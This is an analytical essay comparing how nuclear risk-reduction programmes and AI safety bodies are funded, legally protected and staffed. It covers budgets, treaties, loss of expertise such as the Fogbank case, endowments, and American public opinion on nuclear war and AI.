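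That scheme and a sister programme for Russia's closed nuclear cities (1999 to 2003) had no treaty behind them. The scheme for scientists changed its name several times as its annual budget fell from about $40 million to $15 million, and Congress gave it nothing in 2014. The lack of a treaty meant Congress could stop paying without breaking an agreement, but it explains only part of the scheme's end. The risk had also diminished, since an improving Russian economy left fewer scientists desperate enough to sell their knowledge.

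### When a budget line outlives its purpose

An unchanged total means little if the money moves to other purposes. Under the Energy Department's 2027 request, the total would rise by 1 per cent, but money for the nonproliferation programmes would fall by 10 per cent and money for counterterrorism and emergency response would rise by 29 per cent. The programme that secures nuclear material abroad would lose 26 per cent, though the department says unspent money from 2026 will cover part of the gap.

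A change in accounting had already hidden a weak budget in 2016. The administration moved emergency response from the weapons budget into the nonproliferation account, and that transfer accounted for $234 million of a proposed $299 million increase. Terryn and Tully pointed out that the move did not improve the government's ability to prevent the spread of weapons.

Plutonium disposal shows how a treaty can protect the wrong spending. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. The United States began building a plant in South Carolina to turn its share into reactor fuel. The plant took more than $1.2 billion from the nonproliferation account between 2013 and 2015, while the core programmes were shrinking. The government cancelled the unfinished plant in 2018.

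It then chose the cheaper method of diluting and burying the plutonium. President Donald Trump halted that work by executive order in May 2025. According to the Department of Energy's 2027 budget request, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, equipment for the project will move to a plant that makes plutonium cores for new warheads, and disposal will continue only as far as the department's legal obligations to South Carolina require. The state wanted the plutonium removed, and the executive order could not cancel those obligations.

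A budget can still be worth keeping after its purpose changes. When Syria agreed in 2013 to give up its chemical weapons, the Pentagon's threat reduction programme already had staff, contracts and legal authority. A Senate committee proposed moving $75 million from work that was ending in Russia to the Middle East, particularly for Syria's weapons. If the government had closed the programme when the missiles were gone, it would have had to start again. An organisation should therefore be judged on whether it can still do its original work if the need returns, as well as on how much it spends.

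### Inspectors who stayed and an agency that closed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a stronger basis than any American programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, which check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. The need for inspectors depends on the amount of nuclear material and the number of sites, not on public opinion about nuclear war. The agency's member states share its costs by a fixed scale, and a state that falls two years behind can lose its vote. The regular budget is roughly €400 million a year, and more than a third of it goes to inspections.

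This arrangement protects the budget from collapse but makes it hard to increase. From the mid-1980s until 2003, the main contributors kept the regular budget roughly constant after inflation, although the agency had more material to inspect and had learned from Iraq that it needed more intrusive methods. The agency relies on voluntary contributions for some of what the regular budget doesn't cover. The US Energy Department supports the agency's inspections with money from the nonproliferation account, which Congress decides on every year.

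The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also had a basis in law. Congress created it in 1961 to advise the president and help negotiate treaties. It was small, with around 250 staff and a budget of about $40 million in the 1990s. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to merge it into the State Department. The Clinton administration agreed in April 1997, when it needed Senate votes for a treaty banning chemical weapons. Congress passed the necessary law the next year, and the agency closed on 1 April 1999.

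When the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency closed, the State Department took over its duties, so American arms control continued. But no treaty required the United States to have a separate arms control agency, and no state's economy or large industry depended on this one. Because the agency had been created by law, its opponents needed another law to close it, and they had enough votes to pass one.

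The On-Site Inspection Agency, which the Pentagon set up in 1988 to carry out inspections under the INF Treaty, went through a similar merger with less at stake. In 1998 it became part of the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which also took over Cooperative Threat Reduction. The inspections continued because the treaties still required them. A separate agency may give a subject more influence inside government, but a treaty obligation to another country protects the work better than an agency's independence does.

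### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so little inspection work remained when the treaty expired.

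Treaty expiry has so far brought little money back to nuclear risk reduction, though it might be expected to if treaties reduce funding by making the danger look smaller. In April the National Nuclear Security Administration asked for $27.4 billion for warheads in 2027, 35 per cent more than the regular 2026 budget. The proposed increase of $7.1 billion is about three times the whole nonproliferation account.

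The expiry did not cause most of this growth. Congress had already given the warhead programme an extra $3.9 billion in 2025, and several modernisation projects are years old. But congressional committees have since proposed expanding the work further. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would authorise up to two new or modified nuclear weapons. The House committee's version would set a target of at least 180 new plutonium cores a year by 2050, up from the current goal of 80.

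Money for arms control has hardly changed. The budget line for treaty verification technology, export reviews and inspection support would rise by 1 per cent to $214 million. The Energy Department also plans to finish refurbishing a site in Texas where it can test ways of monitoring warheads for future treaties. This spending keeps some expertise available for negotiators, even though they have no treaty to apply it to.

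Appropriators may cut the nonproliferation account as well. Both armed services committees approved the requested $2.39 billion, but they only set a ceiling. The House Appropriations Committee, which helps decide the actual amount, proposed $2.08 billion, saying it wanted to reduce other countries' long-term dependence on the United States. The Pentagon has proposed cutting Cooperative Threat Reduction by 22 per cent and gives a similar reason, sharing the burden with allies.

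Greater danger can therefore increase government spending without increasing spending on safety. A government alarmed by a rival's weapons can negotiate or build more of its own, and the 2027 budget allocates far more to building. The same could happen with AI if fear of a rival's systems led a government to fund faster development instead of better testing.

### The public bodies that work on AI safety

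The nuclear record suggests four tests for whether a public body will keep its funding:

- what law, if any, requires it to exist;
- how far ahead its money is settled;
- whether it has duties that a government must pay for;
- who would defend it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading AI systems before release, advises officials and has more than £15 million for outside research grants. Its budget was about £66 million a year in 2025. The government's 2025 spending review set departments' day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29, so the institute can plan further ahead than an American agency can, although a minister can still move money within a department.

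No act of Parliament requires the AI Security Institute to exist, so a minister could change its purpose or close it. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it in a speech in Munich. ADS Advance's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) reports that the new name was meant to reflect a focus on crime and on serious risks with security implications. Cooperative Threat Reduction was also justified in different ways over time. The new name may have protected the institute by linking it to national security, a cause with more defenders, and the institute still tests models for dangerous abilities.

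The American body is weaker. Biden's Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Trump's commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Neither step needed a vote in Congress. For 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute, less than 0.5% of the nuclear nonproliferation account. Congress normally has to renew such funding every year.

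Both bodies depend on consent, much as the dismantlement work in Russia did. Americans could not stay at Russian missile sites after 2013, even though Washington had the money and legal authority to continue. The two bodies test unreleased models with the companies' permission, and a company that decides the tests reveal too much or take too long can stop cooperating, even if the government has paid for the testers.

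Some AI testing has more secure funding within the nuclear agencies. The Energy Department's 2027 request includes money to keep nuclear experts who can evaluate what information advanced AI models can produce about nuclear and radiological weapons. This work covers only a narrow part of AI safety, but it belongs to an emergency response programme whose budget is rising. It could outlast a separate AI institute, because the government will need nuclear experts even if its AI policy changes.

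The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position of the three. The European Commission created it by its own decision in January 2024, with initial funding of €46.5 million moved from existing programmes, and could reorganise it the same way. But the EU's AI Act makes the Commission responsible for supervising the providers of general-purpose AI models, and only the European Parliament and the member states' governments together can change that. If the Commission closed the office, it would still need staff to supervise them.

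The act also makes the Commission much less dependent on companies' consent. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company that refuses access. Its position is therefore closer to the IAEA's than to that of the British and American institutes, although the act does not specify how many inspectors it must employ. The EU's current long-term budget ends in 2027, and the next one will show how much the member states are willing to pay.

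### The American order on access to models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the government has gone further in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request.

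The order may give government testers more to do, but a president can't create a budget by executive order, so the money has to come from what Congress has already approved. The next president could also revoke the order on the first day in office. Export controls rest on an act of Congress, so the power to block a model would remain, but nothing obliges a president to use it for safety. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on how the framework worked, which makes it hard to tell whether access has led to serious testing.

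### Laws that make companies pay

A law can also increase spending on AI safety without adding much to a public budget, by requiring companies to do the work. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

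California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Both laws give companies considerable freedom to decide how much testing their plans include, so they probably guarantee less spending than the European rules do.

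A legal duty sets only a minimum, however, and plutonium disposal shows that spending to meet an obligation can achieve little. A company could employ many people to write reports while cutting research that might make its models safer. Regulators would need enough expertise of their own to notice this, so the public bodies' budgets matter even when companies pay for the tests.

The laws also have different defenders than a budget line does. National laboratories lobby for the nonproliferation account because they receive the money. AI companies bear the cost of safety rules, so many have a reason to lobby against them. Some, especially those already doing the required work, may defend rules that also bind their competitors. Firms that sell testing and auditing would have a more direct interest in keeping the rules, but they are still small compared with the companies they would test.

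The table sets out who could end each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Who could end it | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision | A minister | Department's budget, set to 2028–29 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department decision | Commerce secretary or president | Usually annual, from Congress |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision | The Commission, though the duties would remain | EU budget, set to 2027 |
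| US framework for access before release | Executive order | The president | Existing agency budgets |
| EU duties on AI companies | AI Act | European Parliament and member states together | Companies |
| California and New York laws | State law | State legislatures, or Congress by overriding them | Companies |

Arrangements that only legislation can end are safer, but legislators can still end them, as they did with the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Ending the EU's duties would take agreement between two institutions that represent different interests. The state laws are more exposed, because a single act of Congress could override both.

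No AI safety body yet has the main protection for the IAEA's budget, a treaty under which many states accept inspections and share the cost. If governments agreed to limit the training of dangerous AI systems, they would need inspectors to check data centres for as long as the limits applied. That work could sustain public funding for decades. A treaty that only required companies to destroy or retire particular systems would sustain funding for a much shorter time, as the dismantling of Soviet missiles did.

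## Loss of expertise after funding falls

Inspectors need years of training, so a government that signs a treaty can't create an inspectorate with its first year's budget. A donor returning to a neglected field has the same problem. Funding can return within a year, but its effect depends on how many people still know the subject.

Organisations that lose a grant usually stop hiring before they dismiss senior staff. Students notice the lack of jobs and choose other subjects. Experienced people stay, often for decades, and the field still looks healthy. When they retire, the field loses any knowledge they never wrote down or taught to a successor.

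### A worked illustration

Some invented numbers show how slow this can be. Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, 5 per cent of them leave each year and 50 people join, so the total is stable. Then a funding cut reduces recruitment to 20 a year:

experts next year = 0.95 × experts this year + 20

After t years the field has 400 + 600 × 0.95^t experts. It shrinks towards 400, the size at which 20 people leave and 20 join each year. Figures in the table are rounded to the nearest five.

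| Years after the cut | All experts | Ten or more years' experience | Less than ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 10 | 760 | 600 | 160 |
| 20 | 615 | 455 | 160 |
| 30 | 530 | 370 | 160 |

Recruitment falls by 60 per cent at once, but the number of experts takes about 35 years to halve. The number with at least ten years' experience does not change for the first ten years, because everyone who reaches that level in that time joined before the cut. A donor who judged the field by its senior experts would therefore see no damage until the second decade. Recovery is also slow. Even if recruitment returned to 50 people a year ten years after the cut, the field would have only about 855 experts a decade later.

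The illustration assumes that people leave at the same rate at every age. Real fields recruit in waves, so people who joined together tend to retire around the same time. A researcher who joined the nuclear field at 30 in 1985, when foundation money was plentiful, turned 65 in 2020, as MacArthur was reviewing its programme. A cut can also drive out new arrivals, and MacArthur's 2024 evaluation reported that some newcomers were the first to leave.

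### Evidence from nuclear policy

Nobody seems to have tracked how many people worked on nuclear risk reduction over several decades. Most of the evidence is opinion from people in the field, who stand to benefit from more funding for it.

In July 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, held a workshop on nuclear order. In *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, which reflects on the concerns raised there, Gross argues that universities, think tanks and government offices have all cut back their nuclear work, leaving fewer openings for young specialists. He adds that arms control treaties trained generations of inspectors and diplomats, and that the end of New START removes that training. The argument is plausible, but the article is one participant's view and has no workforce figures.

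Ploughshares Fund's *Evolving the Field* (2022) surveyed 158 people in nuclear policy in December 2021. Two-thirds named dwindling funding as the field's most critical challenge. Nearly half were millennials, which suggests the field did not lack young people, but the sample was not representative, and people who had already given up on nuclear work were unlikely to answer.

Entering the field may be harder than the age figures suggest. In 2019 N Square, a group that promotes new ideas in nuclear risk reduction, interviewed 72 professionals based in Washington, according to CSIS's *The Future of the Nuclear Threat Professional Field*. Some of the people quoted in N Square's *Greater Than* complained of haphazard careers and unpaid internships. A field that relies on unpaid work loses recruits who can't afford to work for free, even when plenty of people apply.

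Others think the alarm is exaggerated. *It's an Interesting Time to Work on Nuclear Issues*, an article from IGCC, a University of California institute, describes a decent number of mid-career experts who connect the older and younger generations. The article also promotes a nuclear policy boot camp, so IGCC too has something to gain from its view.

### Evidence from the State Department

In 2005 the State Department began merging its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, which had taken over most of the work of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Former officials described the results at hearings in 2008, published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *National Security Bureaucracy for Arms Control, Counterproliferation, and Nonproliferation* (2009). Andrew Semmel, who had helped carry out the merger, testified that the new bureau had about 16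 per cent fewer permanent staff than the two it replaced, and that some officials had retired early or looked for other jobs. Norman Wulf, a former ambassador for nonproliferation, said that the government's expertise in IAEA inspections was still dwindling.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found a much smaller change in total positions. Its report *State Department* (2009) says the affected bureaus had 440 positions in 2004 and 434 in 2008, because a third bureau grew as the other two shrank. But a senior official said that the department had gone from three offices with 22 people working on strategic arms talks with Russia to one office with four.

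The official presented this as a gain in efficiency, with some justification. An inspector general had reported that some arms control staff were embarrassed at how little they had to do, while their nonproliferation colleagues were overworked. The Bush administration also had little interest in new treaties. But those 22 people were a reserve of expertise for a later administration that might want new treaties.

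That government took office in 2009 and negotiated New START in about a year. It could presumably draw on the Pentagon, the laboratories and former officials, so the loss of one office did not end its ability to negotiate. Making up for lost expertise in this way may be harder now. People who were mid-career in 2009 are closer to retirement, and the State Department has since planned another merger of its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. Officials quoted in the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* expected the merger to reduce the government's capacity further.

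### Evidence from weapons work

The best workforce data cover people who build, maintain and guard nuclear weapons. These people don't work on reducing nuclear risk, and their budgets are rising, but the data show what happens when many experts retire at about the same time.

In 2005 about 37 per cent of the workers with critical skills at eight American weapons facilities were at or near retirement age, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005). Most of the programme managers GAO interviewed believed they could still maintain the skills they needed, and they did find workers. *Securing the Future* (McAllister, 2026), which the National Nuclear Security Administration funded, puts the workforce of that agency and its contractors at about 62,000. About 18 per cent of them can now retire, and more than half have spent less than five years at their current site.

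The 2005 and 2026 figures cover different groups, so they don't measure a trend, but together they suggest that money can restore the number of workers long before it restores their experience. McAllister also cites a 2022 study by RAND, a research organisation, which found an "age bathtub" in many parts of the nuclear workforce, with many people near retirement, many beginners and few in between. The shortage of mid-career workers matters because they should be learning from those near retirement and teaching the beginners.

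Money can't replace some kinds of experience. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, so someone who was 30 then is now 64. A practitioner writing in CSIS's *Losing the Nuclear Edge* warns that the people who worked on the tests are retiring with nobody to take over their knowledge.

### Fogbank

The best-documented case of lost nuclear knowledge concerns Fogbank, a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, then closed the plant in the 1990s and dismantled all but a small pilot facility. In 2000 it began a programme to extend the life of the warheads, which required more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the makers had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

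Relearning the production process delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year, to September 2008, and cost $69 million more than planned. Of that, $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to developing a substitute, and $24 million to keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay.

The loss of staff explains only part of the delay. Managers had recognised the danger in 2000 and had a sensible plan to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant and study a substitute. But they opened the new plant a year late, let the pilot work lapse for lack of money, and put off the substitute because they were confident they could make Fogbank again. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concluded that the audit was evidence of mismanagement, not of missing expertise. A government spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* also denied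 that the agency had lost crucial skills.

Both explanations can be true. Better managers would have had more time to rediscover the process, but they would not have needed to if someone had kept the knowledge. The laboratories eventually succeeded. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* notes that officials had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for new warhead designs, when the remedy was to give its production some priority. People who warn of vanishing expertise may therefore be promoting something else, in this case new warheads.

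Los Alamos eventually traced the technical trouble to modern cleaning methods, which removed an impurity found in the original ingredients. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even a careful manual might have left it out.

Good records still help after a plant closes. The Rocky Flats plant, which made the plutonium cores of American warheads, has closed, but its staff documented every process in detail. Los Alamos still uses those records (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

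Nuclear policy has no exact equivalent of Fogbank, since its treaties, inspection manuals and policy papers are on file for newcomers to read. But newcomers can't learn from these documents which Russian official can be trusted with an informal proposal, or why negotiators rejected an obvious idea thirty years ago. That kind of knowledge is easier to lose than a warhead material, and its value is harder to estimate.

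### Endowments as protection

Donors have tried to preserve expertise by funding permanent institutions. In the early 1970s McGeorge Bundy, the president of the Ford Foundation, and Paul Doty, a chemist at Harvard, worried that the first generation of arms control experts would have no successors. In 1973 Ford funded university centres to train new experts. It gave Harvard $3 million and gave Cornell $400,000 over five years.

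Harvard's centre supported 11 fellows in its first year and more than 400 over the next 25 years. Its researchers wrote the study that helped persuade Congress to begin Cooperative Threat Reduction in 1991. The most valuable result of the 1973 grant may therefore have come 18 years later. For much of that time, a strict reviewer could have found little to show for the money.

Ford later endowed the Harvard centre, and the Belfer family endowed it again in 1997. An endowment can guarantee that a centre survives without paying for much nuclear research, and the Belfer Center, as it is now called, has continued to need grants. MacArthur gave its Managing the Atom project about $20 million between 1987 and 2021.

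Cornell's programme fared worse. In 1978 the university accepted $500,000 from Ford for a permanent fund and added $250,000 of its own. It also promised to pay the Peace Studies Program an extra $30,000 a year, rising over time. Adjusted for inflation alone, that payment would have been nearly $150,000 in 2025. According to Matthew Evangelista, a Cornell political scientist who belongs to the programme, the university never paid it, although it provided some office space and administrative help.

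Evangelista is an interested party, but the record partly supports him. In 1983 a Cornell vice president wrote that the university might be "delinquent" on a related promise to raise more endowment. Ford could have objected, but by then its priorities were changing and the people who had negotiated the grant were leaving. The endowment was worth much more than the unsecured promise. It kept a small programme going, and the weekly seminar that Ford's first grant supported still meets.

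MacArthur had a similar problem in 2002, when it offered to pay for new university posts for scientists working on security if the universities would fund the posts afterwards. Cornell created a new post, but many other universities used the money for posts they already had.

Public money can also keep expertise in place. European governments supported peace research institutes in cities such as Frankfurt, Oslo and Stockholm, and those institutes continued after the Cold War. But in March 2025 the Trump administration dismissed most of the staff of the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress funds.

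Endowing AI safety organisations would be expensive. At a payout of 4 per cent a year, an organisation needs an endowment 25 times its annual budget. Redwood Research's latest grant is worth about $35 million a year, so replacing it permanently would take about $875 million, nearly half of what all private funders expect to give in 2026. Donors who think the next few years will be decisive have good reason to spend that money now. Endowing a few professorships would cost far less and keep some people teaching the subject through a funding slump.

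### The AI safety workforce

AI safety has the opposite age profile to the nuclear field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 400 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, while the number of people in policy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. The author listed organisations and estimated the size of each, but later acknowledged having missed some. If the 2022 list was less complete than the later one, the estimates exaggerate the growth.

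If these figures are accurate, the field grew by about 40 per cent a year, and at least 700 of the 1,100 people, or 64 per cent, had joined within the previous three years. Few of them will retire soon, so AI safety is in little danger of the slow decline in the illustration above. But newcomers have weaker ties to a field and can change careers easily, which makes a fast decline more likely.

In the same illustration, suppose 20 per cent of the experts leave each year instead of 5 per cent, and 200 people join. If a funding cut again reduces recruitment by 60 per cent, to 80 a year, the field halves in about eight years instead of 35. The 20 per cent is an assumption, since nobody appears to publish a leaving rate for AI safety. Other donors would at least see the damage early enough to respond.

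Recruitment depends heavily on training programmes that donors support. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, ARENA teaches engineering skills, and MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Much of this system was in place before public interest in AI rose in 2022, which helped the field grow quickly afterwards. Coefficient Giving has supported all three programmes. If that funder left, the field could lose grants and its main sources of new people at the same time.

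The nuclear field has recovered from a similar loss of expertise before. *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* (Benedict, Platz and Schlater) describes how young people avoided security studies after the Vietnam War. MacArthur responded in the 1980s with fellowships for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and independent writers. A board member hoped the fellows would ask established scholars "rude questions". The fellowships worked, but they took a large donor and many years.

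Published research gives AI safety some protection that Fogbank lacked. The number of safety papers accepted each year at leading AI conferences rose more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, from a very low base, and their share of all accepted papers rose more than 25-fold. Papers leave out much of what a skilled experimenter knows, but a researcher who returned to the subject after a slump would have a large literature to start from. AI systems also change quickly, so some of today's know-how will be obsolete in a few years anyway.

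### University and government posts

Universities could keep AI safety expertise through a funding slump, as Harvard did for arms control. Coefficient Giving made the founding grants for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown in 2019. Both were five-year grants, not endowments, so they resemble Ford's first round more than its second. The number of permanent academic posts in AI safety would be a better measure of how secure this expertise is than the number of centres, but there seems to be no reliable count of those posts.

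Retention at the government institutes is also poorly documented, but both the American and the British institutes have lost leaders. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, now leads the donor-funded organisation Resolution. Two departures are too few to establish a rate, and Irving still uses his skills in independent research. But they show that the institutes compete with both companies and donor-funded organisations for the same few people.

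RAND identified competition for workers between employers inside and outside the federal government as a particular concern for the nuclear workforce. McAllister reports that salary controls and a lack of suitable contracts for retired experts make it harder to keep people. Her recommendations include staff exchanges between employers and better ways of recording what retiring staff know. An AI institute could also use exchanges, though a tester on loan from an AI company should not examine that company's models.

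### What hiring by AI companies changes

AI companies want many of the skills that safety researchers have, so a person who can test a model for deception or study its inner workings can usually find a company job if a grant ends. A specialist in verifying warhead limits has few options, because governments are almost the only employers. If donors left AI safety, a larger share of its expertise would therefore survive than in the nuclear field.

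How much expertise survived would depend on why the donors left. If they had moved to another cause, companies could hire many of the researchers, but few companies would be hiring if a fall in AI share prices had cut both donations and company budgets.

It also covers some skills better than others. Companies need people who can train, test and monitor models, but have less need for people who design inspections of company data centres or draft international agreements. Nearly half the field appears to do non-technical work, based on the count of 1,100. A technical researcher may also take a company job improving products, which would use their engineering skills but not their knowledge of safety.

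AI companies can hire researchers away even while donor funding is growing, because they offer high pay, large amounts of computing and access to the newest models. Each experienced researcher they hire leaves one fewer to train newcomers elsewhere. A count of everyone with safety skills would not show this loss, much as the State Department's steady total did not show that its Russia team was shrinking. If the three Redwood and METR researchers who investigated OpenAI's July 2026 incident had been working at OpenAI, they would have had the same expertise, but their investigation would not have been independent.

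## Whether the danger could come to seem past

Donors and legislators are more likely to keep paying for expertise while they and the public still see a danger. Opinion surveys indicate roughly when Americans stopped worrying about nuclear war, and those dates can be compared with the dates of the treaties and the fall in grants.

### When fear of nuclear war fell

Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, so the results indicate which problems come to mind without prompting. The table uses figures from the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country*. "Fear of war" includes nuclear war and international tensions, and respondents could name more than one problem.

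| Survey | Fear of war | Unemployment | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1982 | 3% | 61% | Four months after the Central Park rally |
| October 1983 | 14% | 41% | A month after a Soviet jet shot down a Korean airliner |
| January 1985 | 27% | 20% | Two months before Gorbachev took power |
| April 1987 | 23% | 13% | Eight months before the INF Treaty |
| September 1988 | 5% | 9% | Nine months after the INF Treaty |
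| November 1989 | 1% | 3% | As the Berlin Wall opened |
| March 1991 | 2% | 8% | Four months before START |

An issue's rank depends on what else is worrying people. Hardly anyone named war in October 1982, at the height of the freeze movement, because unemployment dominated the answers. War moved up the list as unemployment moved down. Unemployment can't explain the fall in mentions of war after April 1987, because worry about unemployment was falling too. The Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Military Threats Plummets but Nation Worries About Japan* reports a similar point from Gallup's pollsters about a survey in early 1989, in which 9 per cent named international strains. They said earlier low readings had come during severe economic distress and this one had not.

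Americans' expectations of nuclear war fell much less than its rank among the top problems they named. In April 1982, 48 per cent thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years. Moore's *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion* puts the figure at 28 per cent by about 1991. Only 2 per cent named war as a top problem at that time. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993) cites a similar fall in the share who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 per cent or higher, from 52 per cent at the end of 1983 to 29 per cent in 1989.

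People could worry a lot about nuclear war without considering it the country's top concern. Powell, who analysed archived polls for a master's thesis, describes a December 1983 survey in which 60 per cent of people said the possibility of nuclear war worried them personally "a lot", rather than "a little" or "not at all". In another survey that month, only 18 per cent named a nuclear issue as the country's top concern, while 52 per cent named an economic one.

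*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found the same gap. About 77 per cent of Americans supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, but most seldom thought about nuclear war and did nothing to prevent it. Where voters rank a problem is therefore a better guide to its political weight than whether they worry about it, because they can worry about a dozen problems but usually act on only one or two.

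### What the timing can and cannot show

The INF Treaty falls between the last high reading of concern and the first low one, so it could have caused the drop. START and the collapse of the Soviet Union came too late, because almost no concern was left by 1991. *Nuclear Deposturing and U.S. Public Opinion* (Hinote 1994), a study for the US military command in charge of nuclear forces, attributes the decline in fear to the Soviet collapse, but its own graphs show concern falling sharply in the late 1980s.

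The grants fit this explanation less well. Two-fifths of the foundations that stopped funding international security between 1984 and 1994 had done so by 1988. Fear of war was near its peak for most of those first four years, so many of these early departures probably came before public concern fell. Falling concern may have contributed to the later ones, but it can't have started the decline.

Even a perfect match in dates would not prove that the treaty reduced concern or that lower concern reduced grants. Gallup's two readings are 17 months apart, so the drop in concern could have begun before the treaty. Gorbachev's reforms and his meetings with Reagan could have reassured the public and the foundations separately. The foundations' departure could also have lowered public concern by leaving fewer people to warn of the danger. Minutes of board meetings would be better evidence than dates,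 but few foundations publish them.

Hinote found no polls taken after the Gulf War of 1991 that asked about the chance of world war, and concluded that polling agencies no longer thought it a big issue. A gradual return of fear in the 1990s might therefore have gone unnoticed for years.

### Later warnings brought back little money

Expectations of nuclear war eventually rose again. In June 1998, just after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, 37 per cent of Americans thought their country was likely to be in a nuclear war within ten years. A more recent YouGov poll found 46 per cent, close to the 1982 figure, though the two pollsters used different methods. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, say much of the increase came after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

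Private funding did not recover in the same way. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, foundations committed over $700 million within months to causes they thought the new president threatened, such as immigrants' rights and action on climate change. Callahan found no big initiative on war or nuclear weapons among them. Foundations can evidently move fast when alarmed, so slowness alone does not explain the weak response.

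Some donors did respond to the danger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gained small donors during the 2017 crisis over North Korea, and the Ploughshares Fund raised money for work on North Korea and Iran. The Manifold list shows total nuclear funding rising in 2017 and 2018, but those totals are doubtful and the rise did not last. MacArthur left the field a few years later, while the danger was growing.

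Toma told Inside Philanthropy in *The World Is Getting More Dangerous* (2018) that foundations rarely change their strategies in response to the latest crisis. The same inertia should keep funders from leaving quickly, but ending a programme is easier than starting one. A board can end a programme with one vote, while a new one needs staff, a strategy and organisations to fund.

Callahan adds that grants tend to follow protest, and there was little protest. Meg Gage, who helped fund the peace movement in the 1980s, said that philanthropy "can't get something started that doesn't exist", though she acknowledged that activism is hard to build without money. Donors in 1982 could support an existing mass movement, but when people were afraid again in 2022, there was no movement of that size to fund.

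### How much Americans worry about AI

Worry about AI is widespread. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Eight in ten said the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to protect workers (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

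Concern about AI differs moderately by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

These questions resemble the one that 60 per cent answered with "a lot" in December 1983, in that the pollster raised the subject and respondents did not have to choose between it and anything else. Support for safety standards may be as passive as support for the nuclear freeze was. *Most Important Problem* shows that Gallup still asks its open question every month. About a quarter of Americans would have to name AI for it to match the fear of war in January 1985, and high levels of worry do not show that AI is close to that share. In February 2026, 19 per cent of Republicans, 24 per cent of independents and a larger share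 of Democrats told Gallup that government was the top problem.

The elections of November 2026 give some indirect evidence of how voters rank AI among their concerns. AI was newly prominent, but candidates discussed it mainly in terms of jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, but these results are weak evidence of what voters wanted, because such groups often back candidates who are likely to win anyway.

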